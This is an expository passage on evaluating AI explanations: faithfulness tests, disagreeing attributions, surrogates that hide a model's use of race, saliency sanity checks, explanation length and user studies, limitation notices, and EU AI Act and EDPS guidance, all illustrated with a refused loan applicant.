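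Removing pixels can also leave clues. If a bird is cut out of a photograph, a model may still recognise it from the shape of the hole. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), a later test, ROAD, showed that such shapes leak information, and it fills in the missing parts instead of retraining the model. Two newer tests, F-Fidelity and GOAR, are also designed to limit the effect of unnatural inputs.

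Researchers still commonly use insertion and deletion tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) compares explanation methods by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score on 1,000 images. The result can depend on how the test alters the images, so the paper reports two versions.

### Full totals that disagree

Even attributions that add up exactly to the score can be misleading when features interact. In an example adapted from Sundararajan and colleagues, a bank gives each applicant two ratings and uses the lower one as the score. An applicant with ratings of 1 and 3 therefore scores 1. With a baseline of zero for both ratings, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole score to the first rating, while a method based on Shapley values, like SHAP, attributes half to each.

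Both explanations add up to 1, so both are complete. But raising the second rating would not change this applicant's score, while raising the first from 1 to 2 would double it. Someone who saw the even split could work on improving the wrong rating. Sundararajan and colleagues, who designed Integrated Gradients, still consider the choice between the two explanations somewhat subjective.

Similar disagreements occur with trained models. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied four explanation methods to one prediction that a patient had diabetes. SHAP showed the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients showed it as evidence for it. Both methods satisfy the completeness rule, so checking the totals could not show which to believe.

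The choice of baseline can have the same effect. Sarpong and Commey cite research that applied Integrated Gradients to the same input twice, first with a baseline of zero and then with one of average values. The two sets of contributions could differ in sign for most features. Sarpong and Commey don't consider this a fault, because comparing an applicant with an average customer answers a different question from comparing her with a blank form. But she needs to know which comparison the bank made, and the total doesn't show that.

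Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing, and their proof covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if its explanation of two models added together is the sum of their separate explanations. They suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. An applicant who wants to know what balance would be enough would learn more if the bank ran her file with balances of $5,000, $6,000 and so on than if it gave her a complete set of contributions.

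Features that rise and fall together cause a further difficulty. People with large debts often miss payments, so one accurate model may rely mostly on debt while another, equally accurate, relies on missed payments. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such situations no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. (There, completeness is a property of the ranking and not a share of the output.)

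### High fidelity and hidden reasons

Fidelity is an average, so it can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose a surrogate matches a bank's model on 9,800 of 10,000 applicants. Its fidelity is 98%, but the 200 it gets wrong could include every self-employed applicant, and they might be the people who most need an explanation.

Developers can also choose a surrogate that makes the model look fairer than it is. Many surrogates may imitate a model about equally well, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes how a developer can select one for both fairness and fidelity. Comparing fidelity across groups of people can help detect this. A large gap is a warning sign, though any imperfect surrogate will have some gap.

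Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether high-fidelity surrogates could lead people to trust a model they would otherwise reject. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to help judges decide on bail. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring both facts the students favoured. The model was a set of if-then rules, so students could read the model itself and give an opinion on it. The researchers also made three surrogates and showed 41 of the students either the model or one surrogate each.

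| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Agreement with the model | Students who would trust the model enough to deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second surrogate | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third surrogate | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

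Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are imprecise, but the differences are very large. Fidelity was almost the same for all three surrogates, so it did not distinguish the two that concealed race and gender. The study measured willingness to trust the model, not whether anyone accepted a wrong recommendation from it.

The surrogates could leave out race and gender because other facts carried much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that in an extreme case, such a surrogate can even have perfect fidelity. Suppose two facts always have the same value, and the model uses the forbidden one while the surrogate uses the acceptable one. The surrogate will match the model's prediction for every person while giving the wrong reason for it.

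The model's use of race and gender can matter even if a rule without them gives the same answer for 98.2% of defendants. The test data covered roughly 8,000 defendants, so the remaining 1.8% is about 140 people. The agreement may also disappear in a place where the other facts are less closely related to race. The students who read the model's own rules were judging which facts it used, and the third surrogate misreported those for every defendant.

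Researchers later found ways to manipulate other kinds of explanation. SHAP and LIME, another popular attribution method, run the model on many slightly altered versions of a case. Slack and colleagues built models that base their decisions about real people on a protected feature such as race, but switch to a harmless feature for the altered cases. The explanation then shows the harmless feature as the most important. This manipulation works because the altered inputs are unnatural, a weakness that deletion tests share.

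Rawal and colleagues designed a test, AXE, that avoids artificial cases. It takes the features an explanation ranks highest and checks how well they predict the model's outputs on real data. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated Slack and colleagues' deception and found that AXE always scored the correct explanation above the others. But AXE should work less well on Lakkaraju and Bastani's extreme case, because a harmless feature that always matches the forbidden one predicts the model's outputs equally well.

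*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that a company can hide a model's unfairness from auditors who rely on post-hoc explanations and do not inspect the model directly, even when everyone can see the model's predictions. Explanations may still help auditors in practice, but they cannot guarantee that a model is fair.

### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

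An explanation can also look convincing when it has little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. They replaced what trained image classifiers had learned with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output down. A heatmap that explains what a model has learned should then change a great deal.

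Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same heatmaps throughout, even as the network's weights were randomized. Plain gradients and GradCAM changed as they should. With Integrated Gradients, the plus and minus signs were soon scrambled, but the outline of the bird in one photograph remained visible. The contributions would still have added up correctly, because the completeness rule holds for networks with random weights as well as trained ones.

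In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new models to memorise the shuffled labels. These models could only guess the labels of unfamiliar images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the model had learned what a zero looks like. Some of the heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model. Someone who sees a bird's outline could easily take it as proof that the model had recognised the bird.

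In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) question how much these tests prove. They cite work in which Integrated Gradients passed once the comparison accounted for plus and minus signs. They also show that the first test rewards noise. A heatmap of random speckles gets an excellent score because it changes completely every time, even though it contains no information.

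Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct heatmap should stay partly the same when only the model's upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, that surface cannot affect the output, whatever the upper layers do. In their own test, which hid parts of the image and measured the effect on the model, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. They conclude that researchers should not use the randomization test to rank explanation methods.

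Their argument about the lower layers is much weaker once every layer is random, and Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps hardly changed even then. The test can therefore still give reason to suspect a method. Passing it proves little, as Nauta and colleagues and Sarpong and Commey point out, because an explanation can depend on the model and still describe it badly.

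### Testing correctness as well

A completeness score needs to be paired with a test of correctness. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) compares completeness to recall and correctness to precision, two standard measures of accuracy. Completeness is the share of the model's real reasons that the explanation includes, and correctness is the share of the explanation's reasons that are real. If a bank's model uses six facts and the letter explaining its decision lists thirty, including those six, the letter is 100% complete but only 20% correct.

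To measure both, researchers need to know what the model's output actually depends on. In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) set every number in a small image classifier by hand, so they could calculate how much each pixel contributed to the output and compare this with the heatmaps.

| Method | Pixels that counted for the answer | Pixels that counted against it |
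|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | precision 0.70, recall 0.76 | precision 0.44, recall 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | precision 0.70, recall 0.77 | precision 0.47, recall 0.75 |

SmoothGrad found the pixels that counted against the answer nearly as well as those that counted for it, but it also wrongly marked many others. Recall alone would not have shown these errors. The classifier was much simpler than a real one, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

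Developers can run similar tests on more realistic models. Nauta and colleagues describe training a readable model, explaining it as if its rules were hidden, and comparing the explanations with those rules. Developers can also plant a clue in the training data, confirm that the model has learned to use it, and check whether the explanation reveals it. For example, a bank could make postcode decisive in a test version of its model and check whether its refusal letters mention postcode.

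Developers can also test whether the contributions predict what the model will do. The measure is called infidelity, and lower is better:

infidelity = average of (change the contributions predict − actual change in output)²

If the explanation gives debt a contribution of −1.2, replacing her debt with a typical customer's should raise the score by 1.2. This test catches errors that can exist even when the total is correct, including many caused by interactions. But the result depends on which changes the tester tries, and some of those may again create customers who could not exist.

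Sarpong and Commey cite research in which popular measures of faithfulness agreed only weakly, and the explanation method that ranked best on one measure often ranked worst on another. They recommend using several measures and reporting where the results disagree.

All these tests compare an explanation with a model, so none of them can show what a reader will infer. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found little evidence on how qualities like completeness relate to an explanation's suitability in real use, although Todd Kulesza and colleagues did vary completeness and measure what users understood. The refused applicant could receive all six exact contributions and still decide that her postcode hardly mattered because −0.2 is a small number. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, people misread the model even when they were given an entire decision tree or equation, which is as complete and correct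 as an explanation can be.

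## How short can an explanation be before it misleads?

Participants in Xuan and colleagues' study misread the model even when they could see all of it, so a bank might decide to show people less. But when the bank shortened the refused applicant's list, it dropped her postcode, which alone was enough to decide her case. The bank needs to know how much effort a shorter explanation saves and whether it causes new mistakes.

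### Counting features, rules and words

According to Nauta and colleagues, explanations should be compact because people can take in only so much at once. Researchers usually measure compactness by counting, and what they count depends on the kind of explanation.

| Explanation | What researchers count | A problem with the count |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Features shown | "Total debt" and "debt as a share of income" count as two, though they tell the applicant nearly the same thing. |
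| Rule set | Rules, and conditions in each rule | A rule can be short because it uses a term the reader has to look up. |
| Decision tree | Nodes, meaning the questions and final answers | A tree with 31 nodes may put an applicant through 4 questions or 15, depending on its shape. |
| Counterfactual | Features changed | One large change counts as shorter than two small ones, even if it is harder to make. |
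| Written rationale | Words | Cutting a caveat shortens a letter as much as cutting a repetition. |

These counts are easy to compute and need no human participants, but they measure only part of compactness. Liao and colleagues point out that "necessary information" depends on the task, so researchers may have to define it separately for each use or ask the readers. For example, an applicant who wants to reapply needs to know what balance would be enough, while one who suspects discrimination needs to know whether the model uses her postcode. A list of two features would be equally short for both applicants, but it might not help either.

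### Why a count misses the effort

People remember information in familiar units, which psychologists call chunks. The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember until the reader splits them into CIA, FBI and NSA, which leaves only three things to remember. A loan officer may read "two delinquencies and a charge-off" as one chunk, while the applicant has to look up both terms.

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tried to count the chunks in charts of generalised additive models, which have one curve for each feature. They split each curve wherever it switches between rising and falling, so a curve with three turning points has four chunks. When a feature has a straight-line effect, the chart can show it as a straight line or a single bar.

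To find out how much effort each element takes, the researchers timed 305 people as they studied one of 27 versions of a house-price explanation and tried to memorise it. In the resulting formula, each chunk of a curve adds 0.039 to the logarithm of the reading time, each straight-line graph 0.071 and each bar 0.048. Curves had between three and four chunks on average, so a typical curve adds about 0.13, nearly three times as much as a bar, although a count of features would treat the two as equal.

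The formula accounts for only about a third of the variation in reading time, even with the reader's age and memory included. The evidence is also weaker for turning points than for curves in general. Versions with more curves nearly always had more turning points, so the study could hardly separate their effects. In the original regression, before the researchers combined the two measures, extra chunks went with slightly shorter reading times for a given number of curves. It is safer to conclude that people take longer to read a curve than a bar, though the reason is unclear.

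Abdul and colleagues then compared three explanations of house prices: one with bars only, one with curves only, and a mixture they had chosen to be about as accurate as the curves and as easy to read as the bars. Each of 381 people saw one version.

| | Bars only | Mixture | Curves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | shorter | shorter | longest |
| Redrawing the explanation from memory | better | better | worst |
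| Answering "what if" questions | least accurate | in between | most accurate |

Participants also answered "what if" questions about how much the price would change if one factor went from one value to another. They could look at the explanation while they answered, so memory was not the problem. With bars, they had to multiply a weight by a change, and one complained about having to do "a large portion of the math", whereas with a curve they could read the two values off the chart. The shortest explanation was quick to read because it left the calculation to participants when they came to use it. An applicant has to answer the same kind of question when she decides whether to save more or borrow less.

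All of these people were good at reading charts. Only 398 of the 1,858 who tried to take part passed the chart-reading test. Bank customers would probably find all three versions harder. The three groups reported that the explanation took similar mental effort, so a survey would have missed the difference in reading time.

### What a longer rule set costs the reader

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how different kinds of complexity in rule sets affect people's ability to use them. They invented a system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. A rule might be that a calm alien, or a grumpy one on a rainy day, wants dairy or vegetables. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change in the alien's circumstances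 would alter it. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the results of the 367 who did well enough on the practice questions.

The times below come from the researchers' regression coefficients. Each range covers the meal and medicine versions.

| Change | Extra time per question |
|---|---|
| 10 rules instead of 2 | 8 to 9 seconds |
| 5 new concepts instead of 1 | about 24 seconds |
| Concepts defined separately by name, instead of written into the rules | 8 to 13 seconds |
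| Each condition repeated 5 times instead of 2 | 3 to 6 seconds (could be chance) |
| A "what if" question instead of a prediction | 9 to 21 seconds |

Having five times as many rules slowed people down less than having four more concepts. Repeating conditions hardly slowed them, so a measure of compactness that penalises repetition penalises something that makes little difference to readers. A bank could shorten a letter by defining "adverse payment history" at the top and using the phrase three times below, but this might slow its readers down. In this experiment, people were faster when the conditions were spelled out inside the rules, even though the lines were longer.

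None of these changes in size or complexity significantly affected how often people answered correctly. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and think this is why complexity affected only how long they took. A loan officer with a pile of files may not spend the extra 24 seconds, so the same complexity could cause mistakes. Half of the recommendations participants checked were wrong, so they could have accepted bad advice. But they could always work out the right answer from the rules in front of them, which a loan officer can't do when judging whether an applicant will repay.

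### Fewer features, but no more mistakes caught

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people caught a model's mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw its formula, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models were almost equally accurate, so the main difference was how much of the model people had to read.

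The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It therefore greatly overpriced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment that the researchers had invented as a test.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but this did not help them with the odd apartment. In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula, short or long, stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. The researchers found no strong effect of the number of features on whether people corrected the model. The last experiment used only the two-feature formula, and people who saw it again did worse.

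People who saw the eight-feature formula made larger errors on ordinary apartments than the other groups that had a model. This happened in both of the first two experiments, though the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula drew people's attention away from the apartment. Two results support this. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they heard of the model, and seeing the formula then made no difference to how well they corrected the model's errors. In the fourth, some participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They departed further from the model's price, and the harm from seeing the formula disappeared. Removing six features from the formula had not had this effect.

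### Longer answers and misplaced confidence

The length of a written explanation can also affect how much people believe an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be correct. For 179 of them, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest responses, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]," had about nine words and gave no reasons.

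People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with no reasons, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a participant would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is guessing. It was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, and the statistical test favoured no difference. The models' internal probabilities scored between 75% and 78% on the same measure.

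The questions were hard for these readers. When they overrode the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They probably could not have checked a long explanation even if they had read it carefully, unlike the students who could compare an LSAT explanation with the argument it discussed. Koch (2026) suggests in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that such readers take length as a sign of expertise. The models in the experiment (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

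Cutting the explanations would have made these readers less confident in every answer, including the right ones. That is an improvement if they are too confident, as they were on the multiple-choice questions, but it would not help them see which answers to doubt. Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence, not whether readers accepted the answers, but Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues that found a similar pattern in behaviour. Very detailed explanations from a medical decision aid increased both trust and over-reliance, while short or missing explanations avoided the over-reliance but also reduced trust.

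### Seventeen people and a music recommender

The best-known argument against short explanations comes from a small study of a music recommender. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) separately varied how truthful an explanation was (its "soundness") and how much of the system it covered. They expected a moderate amount of each to work best.

Seventeen people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science, each named five artists. The system searched 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 with the most similar taste, and picked 20 other artists those users listened to. It then had 100 decision trees vote on songs by those artists, using features such as loudness, tempo and "danceability", and recommended up to eight songs.

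A researcher gave participants explanations on paper as they listened, and after each song asked them why they thought the system had chosen it. Everyone received a full list of the features the system could use, but the other explanations varied by group.

| Group | How the choice of song was explained | Other information | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and full | Four of the 100 real trees | 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, a flow chart of the whole process | Three of the four best scores |
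| Medium on both | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 similar listeners, the system's certainty | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| Truthful but partial | Four of the 100 real trees | 5 similar listeners | Among the worst |
| Simplified but full | A single feature, such as loudness | 15 similar listeners, the system's certainty, the flow chart | Second-best average |

The score for understanding was the number of correct statements a participant made about the system minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. The best score was 8.4. The two groups with the fullest explanations named more features that the system used (5.5 on average, against 4.3 for the others) and fewer that it did not use (4.6 against 6.3). They also thought the explanations were more worth the effort.

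Explanations that were truthful but partial did little good. People who saw the real trees had about twice as many questions and doubts as the others, and kept going back to the sheets about individual songs. Those who also had the flow chart looked at it 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times in the simplified group. One participant in the truthful but partial group admitted at the end that she was still trying to understand the sheet.

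Every participant in every group at some point assumed that the system used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though the complete list of features was on the table in front of them. One woman had read the list several times before she asked whether the computer took lyrics into account. The researcher would not answer, so she read it again and said, "Oh right, so probably not then."

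### When a simplification looks wrong

The single-feature explanations were the closest in the study to those in commercial products, such as a film recommendation that mentions only the genre. They lost people's trust, and the three lowest trust scores all came from this group. One participant said, "It says loudness again", and could not see why the system never used energy or anything else. The system did use other features, but leaving them out of the explanations made it seem less sensible than it was.

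These participants also rated their explanations as incomplete, although the explanations covered as much as anyone else's. People hardly distinguished truthfulness from completeness, since their ratings for the two differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. A bank therefore could not ask its customers to find out whether its letters lack truthfulness or completeness.

Kulesza and colleagues also say that very low soundness increased mental demand. This claim is harder to accept because they report no separate figures for mental demand, and the single-feature group had the best balance of perceived benefits over costs, which included mental demand.

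The loss of trust may have depended on seeing several explanations in a row. People became suspicious of loudness when it appeared in the explanations for song after song. The refused applicant gets one letter with one reason and has nothing to compare it with, so she may well believe it even if it is oversimplified.

### Does coverage matter more than truthfulness?

Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness. They present the study as qualitative, and each group had only four or five people, so one unusually attentive participant could change a group's average. The design also favours completeness, because people who had the flow chart could repeat what they had read when they were later asked to describe the same process. Completeness combined three additions, but almost nobody showed interest in one of them, the system's certainty, which only two people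 mentioned, once each. A researcher also sat beside participants and asked questions, which must have made them read more than they would at home.

The study did not test whether anyone accepted a bad recommendation, and a bad song wastes only a few minutes. The results are therefore evidence about understanding and trust, but not about over-reliance.

Later experiments test the claim only indirectly, and their results conflict. Abdul and colleagues' full curves produced the best answers to "what if" questions, which supports showing more. But the curves also described house prices more accurately than the bars did, so truthfulness could explain part of the advantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' eight-feature formula was completely truthful and complete, yet people did worse with it than with a two-feature formula. The type of material added may explain the difference. Kulesza and colleagues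 added an overview that connected the parts, while the eight-feature formula added six more numbers.

### Setting a minimum for coverage

One way to handle the trade-off is to choose the shortest explanation that still covers enough of the result. Suppose the bank requires its letters to cover at least 80% of the absolute contributions to a score. For the refused applicant, the shortest list that meets this requirement contains debt, missed payments and income, which together cover 81%. Another list, with debt, missed payments, the age of her account and her postcode, also covers 81%. Under this rule, the bank uses the first list because it is shorter, even though only the second mentions the postcode.

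The bank could also require the list to keep any feature that would reverse the decision by itself. In her case, this produces exactly the four-feature list. That list leaves out her income, which counted in her favour, so she might wrongly conclude that it had no effect. Someone still has to decide which omission does less harm, which can't be determined from a percentage.

Abdul and colleagues' method refines the same idea. A program generates many explanations that differ in how many curves, bars and features they contain, and the developer picks one with a good combination of accuracy and estimated reading time. For two of the four datasets they tried, some mixtures of curves and bars were as accurate as the full set of curves and about as easy to read as the bars. For a third, simpler explanations were generally less accurate. The program first drops the features that predict the outcome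 least well, so a feature that matters greatly to a few people and not at all to the rest is likely to be dropped early.

### Layers that open on request

A bank could instead put the main reasons in a short letter and the rest behind a link. Kulesza and colleagues suggest a similar approach, where people first see a concrete explanation of one recommendation and can then open a more general account of the system. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose, but did not test, hiding a model's formula until the user asks for it, so that it does not distract people from the case.

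Layers reduce what everyone has to read without removing information, but the extra detail helps only people who open it. In the music study, half of the participants who referred to the flow chart correctly described how the system worked, a higher share than for any other sheet. Yet the flow chart was among the least used sheets, while participants consulted the explanation of the individual song for almost every recommendation, possibly because it was new each time.

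People skip optional material in other settings too. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study never clicked on a source. In Warren and colleagues' study, fewer participants opened every document when they also had an explanation, so a good first layer may even discourage people from reading the second. If the bank puts the postcode on the second page, many applicants will never see it.

The first layer therefore has to be safe for someone who reads nothing else. The red warning about bathrooms worked as part of the main display. There is no reason to expect a warning hidden behind a click to have the same effect, because the participants who needed it had not noticed anything odd.

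### Letting the reader ask

Liao and colleagues list interactivity among the qualities of a good explanation, meaning that it can answer follow-up questions. The argument for this is that people have different gaps in their knowledge, so no fixed letter can suit everyone. The applicant could ask whether $12,000 in her account would be enough, and the bank's system could run the model with that balance and show her the result. This would also spare her from working out the answer to a "what if" question herself. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, people were slower and less accurate on such questions than on predictions.

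The woman who wondered about lyrics shows how this might help. She had the right question, and a one-word answer would have corrected her faster than rereading the list. But other participants stated that the system used things it did not use, and someone who is already sure has no reason to ask. The applicant who assumes a higher income can only help her will not ask whether it might hurt. Xuan and colleagues' participants were almost as confident about what an explanation left open as about what it showed.

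Letting people experiment is not enough by itself, either. Chromik and colleagues' participants could invent borrowers, but they still predicted the model's output only slightly better than chance. The researchers did not test a version without this option, so it may have helped a little. But it did not give people a good understanding of the model, perhaps because they had to decide for themselves which borrowers were worth trying.

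A bank could reduce the problem by suggesting questions, such as "Could a higher income count against me?" But choosing which questions to suggest is much like choosing what to put in the letter.

### Using a simpler model

The last option is to shorten the model itself. If the bank scores applicants with a four-line points table, it can print the whole table in the letter, and the explanation is short, complete and correct.

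Simplifying a model to shorten its explanation usually makes it less accurate, but sometimes hardly at all. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' two-feature model was nearly as accurate as their eight-feature one, and both explained about 82% of the variation in apartment prices. In one of Abdul and colleagues' four datasets, the simple model with bars was slightly more accurate than the one with curves. In the other three it was less accurate, so a bank using it would refuse more people who would have repaid or lend to more who would not. A developer can measure the loss in accuracy before choosing a model.

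People may also distrust a model that seems too simple. The apartment buyers could see six facts that the two-feature model ignored. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think some buyers may have considered the model crude because nobody told them that those facts would barely improve it. Lage and colleagues also cite two studies in which people sometimes found larger models more interpretable than smaller ones.

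Seeing a short formula did not help participants notice that it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. It did help the researchers, who read the formula in advance, saw that it valued extra bathrooms too highly, and designed the apartment to exploit that flaw. They say this would have been harder with a model they could not read. Having someone study a short model before the first application arrives might protect a bank more than printing the model in every letter.

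## Do statements of limitations prevent misreading?

The bank can tell the applicant what its letter leaves out, however short the letter is. A limitation statement is a notice of what an explanation or system does not show, cannot do or gets wrong. Such notices are easy to add, and lawmakers like them. But most experiments have tested warnings that an AI's answers may be wrong, so they provide evidence about over-reliance. There is much less evidence on whether a notice stops people from misreading an explanation.

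### Limits of the model, the method and the letter

A model's limitations are the cases it gets wrong. The bank's model has no data on accounts at other banks, so it underrates people who keep their savings elsewhere. Even a perfect explanation of the model would not correct that fault.

The explanation method also has limitations. A surrogate tree only approximates the model, and SHAP can give different results for the same applicant when the random seed changes. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* argues that these approximations get less reliable as models get more complex, and that people therefore cannot depend on them to overturn an unfair decision. A notice that the reasons may be inaccurate is honest, but an applicant who wants to appeal still doesn't know which reasons to dispute.

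Even when the method works perfectly, its explanation leaves some questions unanswered, such as how a balance of $20,000 would have affected the applicant.

A notice about one of these limits does not warn readers about the others. "Our AI can make mistakes" is about the model, so it would not have helped the applicant who misread the explanation and planned to reapply at 34.

### A statement for the refused applicant

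Suppose the bank suggests a balance of $14,000 and wants to cover all three kinds of limit. It could add this:

> Our scoring model makes mistakes. It has no information about savings at other banks. If you send us a statement of any such savings, a loan officer will look at your application again. A computer search found the change we suggest, and another search might find a different one. We tested a balance of $14,000 with your other details as they are today. A larger balance, a different income or a later application could give a different result. Facts we do not mention may still have counted. Borrowing money to raise your balance might improve your score, but it would not make this loan easier to repay.

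| Part of the statement | What it limits | The mistake it should block |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes mistakes and cannot see other banks. | Model | "The bank has established that I can't repay." |
| Another search might find a different change. | Method | "My balance mattered most, and this is the only way to get the loan." |
| We tested $14,000 with today's details. A larger balance, another income or a later date could give a different result. | This explanation | "More savings, more income and two more years can only help." |
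| Facts we do not mention may have counted. | This explanation | "The bank ignored my age." |
| Borrowed money might improve the score but not the ability to repay. | This explanation | "Whatever raises my score makes me a safer borrower." |

The opening lines are the most useful, because they give the applicant something to do and the officer something to check. They are also the hardest to write well. The bank can see from the list of inputs that its model leaves out savings held elsewhere, but it rarely finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it may not know which other groups the model scores too low.

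The lines about a larger balance have a different weakness, which is that the bank could run the model with $20,000 in her account, or with her planned income and age, and tell her the result. Writing a caveat is easier than running the test, so a caveat can become an excuse for not running it. It can also mislead, because a vague warning that more savings "could give a different result" might put her off saving even if this model never penalises a larger balance.

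### What developers and lawmakers ask for

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, short documents that accompany a model and describe its intended uses, its accuracy for different groups of people, and any caveats. Developers of large language models now publish system cards, which also cover the safeguards around the model and can run to more than a hundred pages. Few people will open a system card when deciding whether to believe a single answer.

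A card can also describe the model accurately and still mislead readers about how it will perform in use. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites an experiment in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The language models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources. A hospital that saw only the 94.9% figure would have greatly overestimated how often its patients would identify the relevant conditions using the models. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

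Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for scoring individuals' credit, to supply instructions with "concise, complete, correct and clear information". The instructions must cover the system's limitations and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. The article doesn't specify what to do when concision, completeness and correctness conflict. In credit scoring, the instructions go to the bank rather than the applicant.

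Article 14 requires the developer to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limitations and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. The 2024 text applied both articles to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest. Whether the duties already bind a lender depends on whether the postponement was adopted.

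The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives more practical advice. The EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) asks institutions to document five things:

- the type of model and why they chose it
- where the training data came from
- how accurate the system is for different groups
- its potential biases
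- its limitations, including what users should and should not expect of it

All five concern the system rather than the limits of an explanation. The next measure on the same list is to consider techniques such as LIME and SHAP, but the EDPS does not warn about their limits. It gives the example of a LIME heatmap for a chest X-ray and writes that the heatmap helps radiologists understand the model's reasoning. As the tests on saliency maps showed, some heatmaps barely change when researchers scramble the model.

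The EDPS recommends LIME and SHAP a second time as a remedy for misinterpretation, again with no caveat. Its example is a diagnostic tool that gives a patient a score of 0.8, which a doctor takes to mean that the patient definitely has the disease. A SHAP chart would not correct that mistake, because it only divides the 0.8 among the patient's symptoms and test results. A sentence would do better: "Out of 100 patients with this score, about 20 do not have the disease." (This assumes that the tool's scores match how often patients turn out to be ill.)

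The EDPS had covered the limits of these methods elsewhere. In November 2023 it published an issue of *TechDispatch*, its series of reports on new technologies, that explains both the benefits and the limits of explainable AI, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024). Two weeks later, Bernardo (2023) gave one slide of *Explainable artificial intelligence*, a presentation for the EDPS, the heading "Post hoc explanations: not a silver bullet". The 2025 guidance cites the *TechDispatch* issue only in a footnote to its second recommendation of LIME and SHAP, so readers who don't follow the footnote won't find the limits.

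The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published seven weeks before the guidance, is much more sceptical. It includes the belief that explainable AI improves human oversight in a list of common assumptions that can mislead. The EDPS argues that explanations usually clarify routine decisions, but people are most needed for unusual cases, where an explanation may not reveal that the model can't handle the case reliably. A coherent explanation can then create false confidence.

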